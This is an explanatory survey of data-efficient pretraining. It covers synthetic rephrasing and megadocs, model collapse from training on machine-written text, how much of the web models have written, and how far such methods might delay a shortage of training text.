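Kim and colleagues used the same setting as *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with 200 million tokens of real text and no limit on computation. Their text came from 164,000 web pages. The student model had 300 million parameters. The teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote up to 32 new pieces for each page.

In *simple rephrasing*, the 32 articles go into the training text in random order, as if they were unrelated. The team's new idea was to join everything that comes from one page into a single long *megadoc*. *Stitched rephrasing* places the 32 articles one after another and ends with the original page. Inserted reasoning produces a megadoc directly by adding 32 explanatory passages to the page.

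| Method, with 32 generations per page | Loss on web text | Data efficiency | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 3.55 | 1 | |
| Simple rephrasing | 3.41 | 1.48 | 5% |
| Stitched rephrasing | about 3.37 | 1.64 | 6% |
| Inserted reasoning | about 3.34 | 1.80 | 9% |

The efficiencies come from the curve that the earlier paper fitted for its standard recipe,

$$L = 1.89 + \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}},$$

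with $D$ in billions of tokens. (The two approximate losses in the table follow from the same curve.) A loss of 3.55 corresponds to about 345 million tokens and a loss of 3.41 to about 507 million, which is 1.47 times as many. The small difference from 1.48 is due to rounding. Strong weight decay and repetition had therefore already made the 200 million real tokens worth 345 million before any synthetic text came in. Measured against the standard recipe, as in the earlier paper, inserted reasoning would score about 3.1.

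Simple rephrasing leveled off at around 32 articles per page, while the megadocs were still improving. A stitched megadoc of that size has about 24,000 tokens, nearly six times as many as the student can process at once. Part of the improvement was a roughly constant advantage that megadocs showed with the training settings that suit simple rephrasing. The rest came from longer training, since the best megadoc runs took five times as many steps before they overfitted.

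Stitching worked slightly better when the real page came at the end of the megadoc. Kim and colleagues suspect that a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed page from vaguer summaries than from doing the reverse.

### Why loss on real web text can fall

These student models were trained mostly on encyclopedia-style text and explanations, yet they got better at predicting ordinary web pages. This seems odd at first, because a model's predictions normally drift towards the kind of text it was trained on most.

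Part of the explanation is that the training mixture still included the real pages. In a test with two stitched rephrases per page, mixing in real text lowered the loss from 3.521 to 3.456, about 70% of the total improvement from 3.55. The synthetic text also lets the student learn more from the real pages. A student trained on only 200 million tokens soon begins to memorise them. The best number of epochs on the real text rose from four with two rephrases per page to 16 with 32 rephrases.

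Roberts and colleagues' scaling law expresses the trade-off:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R, D, T)$$

$T$ is the number of unique tokens of real text. $E(R)$ is the loss due to the mismatch between the training mixture and the text used for testing. It has one part that rises as real text becomes rarer and another that falls as rewrites supply things the real text has little of. $F$ is a penalty for repetition:

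$$F = P(1-R)^s\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T} - 1\right)$$

$P$ and $s$ are fitted constants, and the penalty is zero when the bracket is negative. Suppose a developer trains on 20 times as many tokens as it has real text. With no rewrites, the bracket is 19. If half of the tokens are rewrites, it is 9. Some rewriting therefore lowers the loss if it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the mismatch with the web.

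Kang and colleagues found independent evidence that the training text most similar to the test text doesn't always give the lowest loss. Of their datasets, the raw web crawl had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text, but mixtures that included rephrased pages gave a lower loss.

### Is the improvement borrowed from the teacher?

The student in the megadoc experiment had 200 million tokens of real text. Its teacher belongs to the Llama 3 family, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many. The data efficiency of 1.8 doesn't count the teacher's tokens. The student may have acquired some of the teacher's knowledge rather than learned more from its own text. In that case, the gain would end once the student caught up with the teacher, and the developer with the best model would have no stronger teacher to use.

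In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to most work on synthetic data. They note that text from a strong teacher can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that students quickly level off at the teacher's performance.

Kim and colleagues used a strong teacher because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't follow instructions. They give several reasons to think that the gains don't all come from the teacher's knowledge. A student with 1.5 billion parameters, closer in size to the teacher, gained more from the synthetic text, by at least 0.06 in loss. This is weak evidence, because the larger student had still read only 200 million real tokens and could absorb more of what the teacher knew. The finding that larger teachers stop helping is stronger evidence, because a teacher with 27 billion parameters should beat one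 with 1 billion if rephrasing mainly passed on knowledge.

They also cite an experiment by Suhas Kotha and co-authors with Llama 3.1. Further training on 1.3 million tokens of articles raised the model's score on questions about them by up to 3.5%. Training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings of the articles raised it by 16.6%. Because Llama 3.1 wrote the rephrasings itself, the knowledge couldn't have come from another model. But it had already learned to write and reason from trillions of tokens, so the experiment shows that a capable model can learn new documents by training on its own rephrasings of them, not that a model can gain from rewriting the text that made it capable.

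One of Kim and colleagues' results gives the objection some support. An ensemble of students distilled from a teacher of their own size, trained on the same 200 million tokens, levelled off at a loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 of ordinary ensembles. Text from Llama 3.1 lowered that limit by at least 0.12. The team infers that rephrasing does something that ensembling can't. A sceptic could reply that distillation, the only method that added no outside knowledge, was also the one that didn't lower the limit.

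A student model can outperform its teacher. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter student had a lower loss than its teacher on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the teacher's training computation. However, a student of the same size trained on web text alone also beat the teacher on six of those 10. The rewrites helped most on computer code, where they lowered the student's loss from 1.106 to 0.694, compared with the teacher's 0.511. The teacher had trained on large collections of code and the student's web pages contained little, so this improvement seems to come from the teacher's knowledge of code. The improvement on code accounts for about a third of the average improvement.

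### Students that generate their own text

Yang and colleagues generated synthetic text without an outside teacher. They first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a fixed set of web pages. Next they searched the same set for pairs of pages on related subjects and trained the model to write the second page when given the first. Finally they had it write new pages and trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together. The extra information comes from the links between pages, which ordinary training doesn't use because it treats each page separately.

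They compared this with repeating the real text, and with an ideal case in which the model had far more of it:

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Total tokens in training | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Unique real tokens in the ideal case | 200 billion | 482 billion |
| Gain in accuracy from synthetic text | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
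| Gain in accuracy in the ideal case | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |

Synthetic text therefore provided 42% and 48% of the benefit of having far more real text. For predicting held-out web text, the synthetic pages provided about half of the ideal improvement in the smaller test but only about a sixth in the larger one, where all the differences were small. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to generate the pages, and the team didn't retune its settings for repeated text, so stronger weight decay might have reduced the gap.

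An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the self-taught model's pages in the smaller test and 8.7% in the larger, compared with 1.8% of real pages. The student models still improved, so the benefit of the text evidently outweighed the harm from its errors, at least on these benchmarks.

Roberts and colleagues ran a stricter test on 5 billion tokens of web text. For each student, they trained a teacher of the same size for one epoch on the same text. They then trained the teacher to follow rewriting instructions, using 7 million tokens of examples from a much stronger model, and used it to rewrite the 5 billion tokens. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, students trained on real and rewritten text beat the best student trained on real text alone. The compute budget included rewriting but not training the teacher. For the largest student, the best share of rewritten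 text grew from 13% with a budget equal to 3 epochs of real text to 71% with a budget equal to 24 epochs. At 71%, rewriting adds 47% to the compute used for training.

The stronger model's 7 million tokens equal only about 0.14% of the number of real tokens, so they can't have passed on much knowledge of the world. The baseline is easier to question, because training on real text alone began to do harm after about three epochs, much earlier than in Q Labs' runs, whose members trained for 32. Better regularisation might have narrowed the gap here as well.

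These two experiments make it hard to argue that all the gains come from a stronger teacher. A model doesn't learn everything in its text during ordinary training, and rewriting the text can help it learn some of what it missed. Neither experiment measures how much of the megadocs' 1.8 would remain with a self-trained teacher. The results on code suggest that most of the gain would disappear for subjects the student's own text barely covers.

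### What developers disclose

Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues report that the makers of Nemotron-CC, a public web dataset, rephrased two trillion tokens. They add that several recent models, including ones from Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba, were pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Kim and colleagues list Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models trained on synthetic text.

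Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known examples of the textbook method. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4 argue that synthetic text especially improves reasoning when the training budget is so large that more web text adds little. They also acknowledge that it makes the model less grounded in facts and more likely to invent them. Meta described a different approach for Llama 4, which used synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after the initial pretraining.

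Amounts like these don't show how heavily a model relied on synthetic text. Two trillion tokens would be 13% of a training set the size of Llama 3's, and 300 billion would be 2%. Both shares are well below the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend. Disclosed totals also leave out machine-written pages that developers unknowingly collect from the web. To minimize such pages, Roberts and colleagues used only web archives from before 2023, which also excludes everything people have written since.

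## The view that training on model output degrades models

Critics worry most about synthetic text that isn't labelled. A developer who uses a teacher model to rewrite web pages knows which text is synthetic, but crawled pages carry no such label, and models now generate a growing share of them. Each new model is therefore trained partly on the output of earlier ones, and its own output is published and used to train the next. If each round loses a little of what people originally wrote, the losses could add up, and the missing parts couldn't be recovered from the models' output.

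*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the *tails* of the data, meaning its rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

### How copying loses the rare cases

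Suppose a word appears once in a text of $M$ words. A very simple model learns only how often each word occurs, and writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random. The chance that the rare word is missing from the new text is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^M \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

If a word is missing from one model's output, the next model trained on that output gives it a probability of zero, and the word cannot return. A word that appeared ten times has only about a 0.005% chance of vanishing in the first round, but its count drifts from round to round and may eventually reach zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to its original count.

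The same thing happens with a Gaussian, or bell curve. Draw $n$ numbers from one, calculate their mean and variance, and throw the numbers away. Then draw $n$ new numbers from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and repeat. Each estimate of the variance is correct on average, so the errors might seem to cancel. But they multiply, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original. After $t$ rounds the typical variance is about

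$$\sigma_t^2 \approx \sigma_0^2\, e^{-t/(n-1)}.$$

With 100 numbers per round, the variance typically falls to 36% of its original value after 100 rounds, and the standard deviation to 60%. If the mean hasn't moved, values more than three of the original standard deviations away from it now turn up about once in 1.5 million draws, compared with once in 370 at the start. After 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation is below 1% of the original.

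The mean also drifts, because each round starts from the previous estimate and nothing corrects it toward the true value. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if the sample size stays fixed and each round replaces all earlier data, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

This example contains only sampling error, which larger samples reduce. Real models also have two other kinds of error. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single Gaussian is fitted to two separate clusters, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. More samples don't remove either error.

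### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on language with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on wikitext2, a standard language dataset, which lowered its perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the process for up to nine generations.

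The paper reports that performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later generations trained on none of the original text. The damage was minor when a random 10% of the original text was mixed in at every generation. Later generations produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

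The experiment shows that the mechanism operates in a real language model, but under harsh conditions. The model was tiny even by 2024 standards. The team also generated text with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search removes unlikely phrases in every round, beyond any lost to sampling error. A developer who wanted to preserve variety wouldn't generate training text this way.

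### Can a small share of synthetic data stop progress?

The 10% result suggests an easy remedy, which is to keep some real text. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that this isn't enough. They studied linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs by giving each input a weight. The real examples follow the true weights, and the synthetic ones follow slightly different weights. When there are many more examples than weights, the error on real data is approximately

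$$E \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each answer, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic rule is from the true one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$, because a model that fits both kinds of example learns a compromise between the two rules, and more examples of the same mixture don't bring that compromise closer to the true rule. Giving the synthetic examples less weight helps, but the limit disappears only if their weight falls towards zero.

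The abstract says that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for larger datasets to stop helping, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, since any fixed share above zero sets a minimum error. What matters in practice is when that minimum starts to dominate. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, the two terms are equal when $n/d = 1/p^2$:

| Synthetic share | Examples per weight at which the terms are equal |
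|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 25% | 16 |

So 1% does little harm until the dataset is enormous. With better synthetic data, the dataset can grow even larger before the harm matters. With $c^2 = 0.1$, every number in the table is ten times larger.

The result assumes that synthetic data is always wrong in the same way and never improves, and that the model can't distinguish synthetic examples from real ones. These assumptions fit language models poorly. Text contains many clues that a language model can use to distinguish one kind of page from another, and Mohri and colleagues found that large models could be trained on shuffled text without harming what they learned from good text. Dohmatob and colleagues also count any data that departs from the test distribution as synthetic, whether a person or a model produced it. By that definition, web crawls have always been full of synthetic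 data, yet models trained on larger crawls have kept improving.

Their own language experiment is less conclusive than the theory. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was trained on simple children's stories and then wrote new ones from the same prompts. Adding moderate amounts of its output to the training data slowed the improvement of other models. The team expected the improvement to level off eventually but didn't observe this. It did level off in a separate test on images of handwritten digits labeled by another network. Mixtures of web pages and rephrased pages lowered the loss in tests by Kang and colleagues and by Roberts and colleagues, but those tests can't rule out a limit at larger scales.

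### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the Gaussian example, each round discards all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the original data stays and each generation's output is added to it. They also used linear regression, adding the same number of examples in each generation.

Earlier work by Dohmatob and others had shown that with replacement the error grows in proportion to the number of generations:

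$$E_n = n\,E_1.$$

Every generation adds fresh noise of the same size to all the noise it inherits. With accumulation, the examples from generation $i$ make up only a fraction $1/i$ of the dataset when they arrive. Their noise shifts the fitted weights by $1/i$ as much, and since the error is a square, it contributes $1/i^2$:

$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

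At generation 10 the sum is about 1.55, compared with 10 under replacement. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. If the dataset grows at the same rate but each generation's data comes entirely from the latest model, the terms are $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, and their sum has no upper limit.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate | Real share when accumulating |
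|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 1% |

This result is a strong argument against the claim that models must become useless, because the error stays bounded even as the real share of the data falls towards zero, but it gives much less support to the hope that synthetic data will replace scarce text. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of its original value. Nine rounds of synthetic data instead raised it by 55%, to about 15 times the error that the same amount of real data would have given.

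Language models did better than the theory predicts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small ones on TinyStories, a set of children's stories with 470 million tokens. These are the losses for a model with 9 million parameters:

| Original text | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced | Generation 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of TinyStories | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
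| All, with low-variety sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| One-fifth | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| One-fifth, three epochs | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not given |

Accumulation lowered the loss in every case, and the larger models showed the same pattern. The second row comes from sampling that strongly favours likely tokens. This sampling ruined the model under replacement, which supports the suspicion that beam search made the results in Nature worse.

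The last two rows show that the synthetic stories helped less than either repeating the original text or adding more of it. Starting from one-fifth of the dataset, three generations of synthetic stories quadrupled the amount of text and lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Repeating the original fifth for three epochs lowered it to 1.99, with less training. Training once on the whole dataset gave 1.82. The synthetic stories were plain samples from a weak model, whereas developers usually choose rewrites and worked solutions.

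GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original TinyStories, and a Mixtral model generated the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. Neither experiment included human text, so neither can show how well accumulation preserves the variety of human writing. The best evidence on variety comes from images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated generated faces alongside real photographs, the average error rose slowly and the model still produced a range of faces, but some rarer features, such as glasses and other accessories, mostly disappeared.

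Later theory adds conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulation prevents collapse only if the data and the model are well behaved. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. The results also concern unchecked text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in linear regression, selection by an outside verifier can prevent collapse.

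### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

1. The average error rises catastrophically.
2. The average error rises at all.
3. The average error grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variety of the output shrinks towards zero.
5. The scaling law changes, so that extra data helps less.
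6. Whole categories of the data vanish or blur together.
7. Rare cases disappear.
8. The model produces things unlike anything in the real data.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In a 2023 experiment by Sina Alemohammad and co-authors, a face-generating model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said that accumulating data had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

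Schaeffer and colleagues found similar shifts within a single paper. In a 2023 version of the OPT experiment, the error rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models had begun to write sequences the original would never have produced, so the result meets the last definition even though the error didn't grow without limit. In the Gaussian proof, the distance from the original grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because the tails vanish.

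Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error unlikely for models trained on the web, because existing web text remains available after each training run, datasets are growing, and developers have already stored large amounts of text from before ChatGPT. (Schaeffer also co-authored the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper.) A total loss of variety is also a remote possibility. In the word-counting example, the number of generations needed to lose all variety is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with a quadrillion tokens it would take trillions of models.

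That calculation doesn't show that rare cases will survive. Suresh and colleagues' result implies that a fact recorded on three pages could vanish within a few generations if each model trains only on the previous model's output, however large the dataset. Storing the original text protects the fact only if developers keep training on that text. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare cases and categories to disappear, though they can't say how many or how fast, and they think the scaling law may change. For models trained on web data, the realistic forms of collapse are the loss of rare cases, a change in the scaling law, and a small rise in average error.

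Declines on rare subjects are also hard to detect. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in a test concern obscure subjects, and the model's loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4. The average loss rises by only 0.002, less than the usual difference between two training recipes. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups, who would bear much of the harm.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a definition more relevant to the data wall: collapse is an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Accumulation in linear regression counts as collapse under this definition, since the error at generation 10 is about 15 times what natural data would give. Both sides can therefore accept the same equations and still disagree about whether collapse occurred, because they define it differently.

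### How much of the web models have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured the share of machine-written pages in Common Crawl. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, ran detectors on them, and corrected the results for false alarms and misses. The estimated share rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since. At the current rate, half of all pages would contain machine-written text in late 2029.

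The machine-written text appears on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses and individuals. It is more common in English than in other languages, and on .com addresses than on .gov or .edu.

The 24% can't be used directly as the synthetic share in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula. It is a share of pages, not tokens, and it counts a page that a person wrote and a model polished as a whole synthetic page. Such a page can contain facts that no model could have supplied. People also choose what to publish, which is a loose form of selection that the collapse experiments leave out.

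Filters may reduce or increase the share of machine-written text in a training set. A developer who favours well-connected sites would exclude much of it, but a classifier that rewards clear explanations might score a fluent machine-written page above a clumsy human one. If developers discarded every affected page, the first training run to use all the text would come only about four months sooner, but the pages are difficult to identify.

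### A test that could decide

Visokay and colleagues measured web pages but didn't train models on them, while the collapse experiments trained models on text the researchers had generated themselves. Neither kind of study shows how the machine-written quarter of a recent crawl affects a model trained on it.

A direct test would train two series of models on datasets of increasing size, one using only human text and the other replacing a fixed share, perhaps a quarter, with machine-written pages as people publish them. If Dohmatob and colleagues are right about language models, the second series' loss will level off while the first's keeps falling. Matching human text would then take a growing multiple of mixed tokens, for example twice as many at one size and ten times as many at a larger size, until no amount would be enough. If machine-written pages are merely less useful per token, the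 multiple will stay roughly constant, and a developer can make up the difference with more of the same mixture.

Adding each generation's output to the old text could keep the average loss low while the models lose facts that appear on only a handful of pages. The experiment would also need to run over several generations, with separate tests of whether the models retain those facts.

The hardest part is finding a human-only dataset to compare with. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that research on collapse gives no procedure for judging an unlabelled body of text, and detection programs make mistakes on individual pages. Crawls from before 2022 are almost entirely human, but they differ from recent ones in subject as well as authorship. Researchers could limit the comparison to subjects that have changed little since then, such as school mathematics or medieval history.

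## Has the shortage slowed progress, and how much time can the methods buy?

A shortage of text hasn't visibly slowed progress. The best AI models have kept improving at a steady rate through 2026, and no training set in the published figures below holds half of the text that Epoch AI considers usable. But developers changed how they train models in late 2024, and the newer methods need very little web text. Gains from those methods could be masking a slowdown caused by the shortage.

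### Published token counts

The Information remarked in 2024 on how little OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed about the data behind GPT-4 and Claude 3. Most of the available figures come from companies that release their models' parameters:

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | up to 18 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36, partly synthetic |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2025 | about 15 |
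| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 15 |

The last two figures come from a commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Both models used about as much text as Llama 3 had a year earlier. The largest total, 36 trillion, is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 75 to 100 trillion unique usable tokens.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are *sparse* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (37 billion and 30 billion respectively). The commenter guesses that the best ratio for such models is about 240 tokens per active parameter, six times his figure for ordinary models. Demand for text grows as the square root of that ratio, so a sixfold increase would multiply demand by 2.4 and bring a shortage about 1.3 years closer. This estimate is rough, but sparse models are now common, and the forecasts based on Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter don't account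 for them.

### Why steady progress doesn't settle the question

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its o3 scored 147.1 four months later. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from data up to December 2025, was about 15 points a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

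A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This training requires tasks, many of them made by experts, and a way to check the answers, but it doesn't require more web pages. So the index could keep rising for some time after pretraining had run short of text.

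Models without reasoning have advanced by only 6 points a year. We can't cleanly credit pretraining with those 6 points and reasoning with the other 8, because non-reasoning models also go through post-training. Developers also now turn many of their best pretrained models into reasoning models, which takes them out of the slower group.

Whether progress appears to have slowed also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures, including a composite of mathematics benchmarks, the index, and the research group METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete. METR's tasks are mostly software work. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and software because programs can check the answers. A shortage of text would probably harm knowledge of obscure subjects more, but these measures barely test it.

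### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 releases offer some evidence about pretraining on its own. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning, came out early in the year. GPT-5 followed in August and was better at many tasks, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably took less computation than GPT-4.5's.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

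Cutting pretraining computation tenfold reduces the text required by a factor of about 3.2, which offsets 1.7 years of growth in demand. Reasoning methods may therefore have delayed a shortage of text by more than some methods designed to do so. But a developer can make this reduction only once. If it then scales up pretraining at the old rate, its demand for text also grows at the old rate.

Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's change of course to the better return on each dollar from post-training, fierce competition, and a lack of time to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5, rather than to a shortage of text. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. According to the same article, a GPT-5 that continued the trend of earlier versions would have needed $10^{27}$ operations of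 pretraining. A compute-optimal run of that size uses about 58 trillion tokens, which is less than the estimated stock.

GPT-4.5 also seems to have performed about as well as expected from the computation used to train it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used the trend across eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to predict the effect of GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in pretraining over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. This is only weak evidence against a wall in early 2025, because Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3 on about the same text, so the trend partly measures how well larger models do without additional text.

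The most advanced models also grew more slowly than the forecasts assumed. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of them used less than three times its training computation. A threefold increase raises the compute-optimal amount of text by a factor of 1.7, while fourfold growth every year over the same period would have raised it by a factor of 5.7. The best explanation for the steady progress so far is that developers found a cheaper way to improve their models before they needed all the text.

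### Paying for tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning has its own supply problem, because someone has to build the training environments. An environment might be a simulated office computer with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has done them. Epoch AI thinks the time it takes to build environments is one reason post-training doesn't grow even faster. It estimates that computation for reasoning training could increase tenfold every four months, but that this pace couldn't last much more than a year from September 2025.

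Transformer reported that AI companies' spending on outside data has reached billions of dollars a year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on computation for research and training at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The Information reported from internal documents that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, owes its fast growth to the biggest AI companies.

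These sums show that developers value expert data highly, but not that web text has run out, since a developer with unlimited web pages would still need tasks for reinforcement learning. The totals also don't separate written answers from training environments, so they can't show which is scarcer.

### Converting a gain into years

Suppose a method makes every unique token worth $k$ tokens. If computation grows fourfold a year, the demand for text doubles each year, and a stock that is effectively $k$ times larger lasts

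$$\log_2 k \text{ years longer.}$$

If computation grows by a factor of $g$ a year instead, the delay is $2\ln k/\ln g$. The last column below uses $g = 5$, Epoch AI's figure for the largest training runs.

| Method | Gain | Years at fourfold growth | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking part of the input | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Megadocs with inserted reasoning | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
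| Ensemble of five models, as measured | 3.75 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ensemble of unlimited size, extrapolated | 5.17 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Slowrun ensemble | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Each extra year of delay requires the gain to double again. To postpone a shortage by a decade, a developer would need a method that made each token as useful as about a thousand tokens are without it.

Overtraining doesn't change these delays if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, because demand still doubles each year from a higher starting point. But it does make repetition more useful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared repeated text directly with fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

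$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U},$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $D$ is the number processed, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss. The average value falls to one half after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

If each repeated epoch is worth half as much as the first, five epochs make a dataset worth $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ times its size, and ten make it worth 5.5 times. A run at 300 tokens per parameter needs 3.9 times as much text as a compute-optimal run with the same computation, so with the same number of epochs it would reach the limit two years sooner. Training the overtrained model for ten epochs instead of five recovers 0.9 of those years, so overtraining still brings the shortage about 1.1 years closer in this case.

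### Gains that overlap

The Slowrun ensemble's 3.3 years can't simply be added to Epoch AI's median date of 2028, because that forecast already assumes that repetition makes text three to five times as valuable. The reference curve in Mandal and colleagues starts from a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens, which suggests that its models made only one pass over the data. If so, the tenfold gain already includes the benefit of repetition, and it should apply to the 75 to 100 trillion unique tokens instead of the 300 trillion effective ones. That would give 750 to 1,000 trillion effective tokens and postpone the date by 1.3 to 1.7 years.

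Multiplying the gains of different methods is just as risky. Masking, megadocs and the unlimited ensemble would together give a gain of $1.3 \times 1.8 \times 5.17 \approx 12$, or 3.6 years, but the few combinations researchers have tested had mixed results.

Rephrasing does seem to combine well with ensembling. When Kim and colleagues added an outside teacher's text to their ensembles, the limiting loss fell by as much as it would on the standard recipe's curve with about 1.47 times as much text. Simple rephrasing without an ensemble gives a gain of 1.48 times, so ensembling kept almost all of that gain.

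The benefits of strong weight decay and small batches overlap more. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) varied the batch size and retuned the other settings for each size. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion unique tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Smaller batches make each update to the model noisier, which probably discourages memorisation. At the best batch size, the weight decay that worked best for one epoch also worked best for 20. A developer who already uses small batches can therefore expect less benefit from stronger weight decay.

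Some gains come from correcting poor training practices. Kim and colleagues kept their training passages in the same order in every epoch. In Min's tests, shuffling the passages lowered the loss at a batch size of 512 from 3.205 to 3.124, and joining the documents into new passages for each epoch lowered it to 3.064. These changes require almost no extra compute, so a fair baseline should include them.

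### From millions of tokens to trillions

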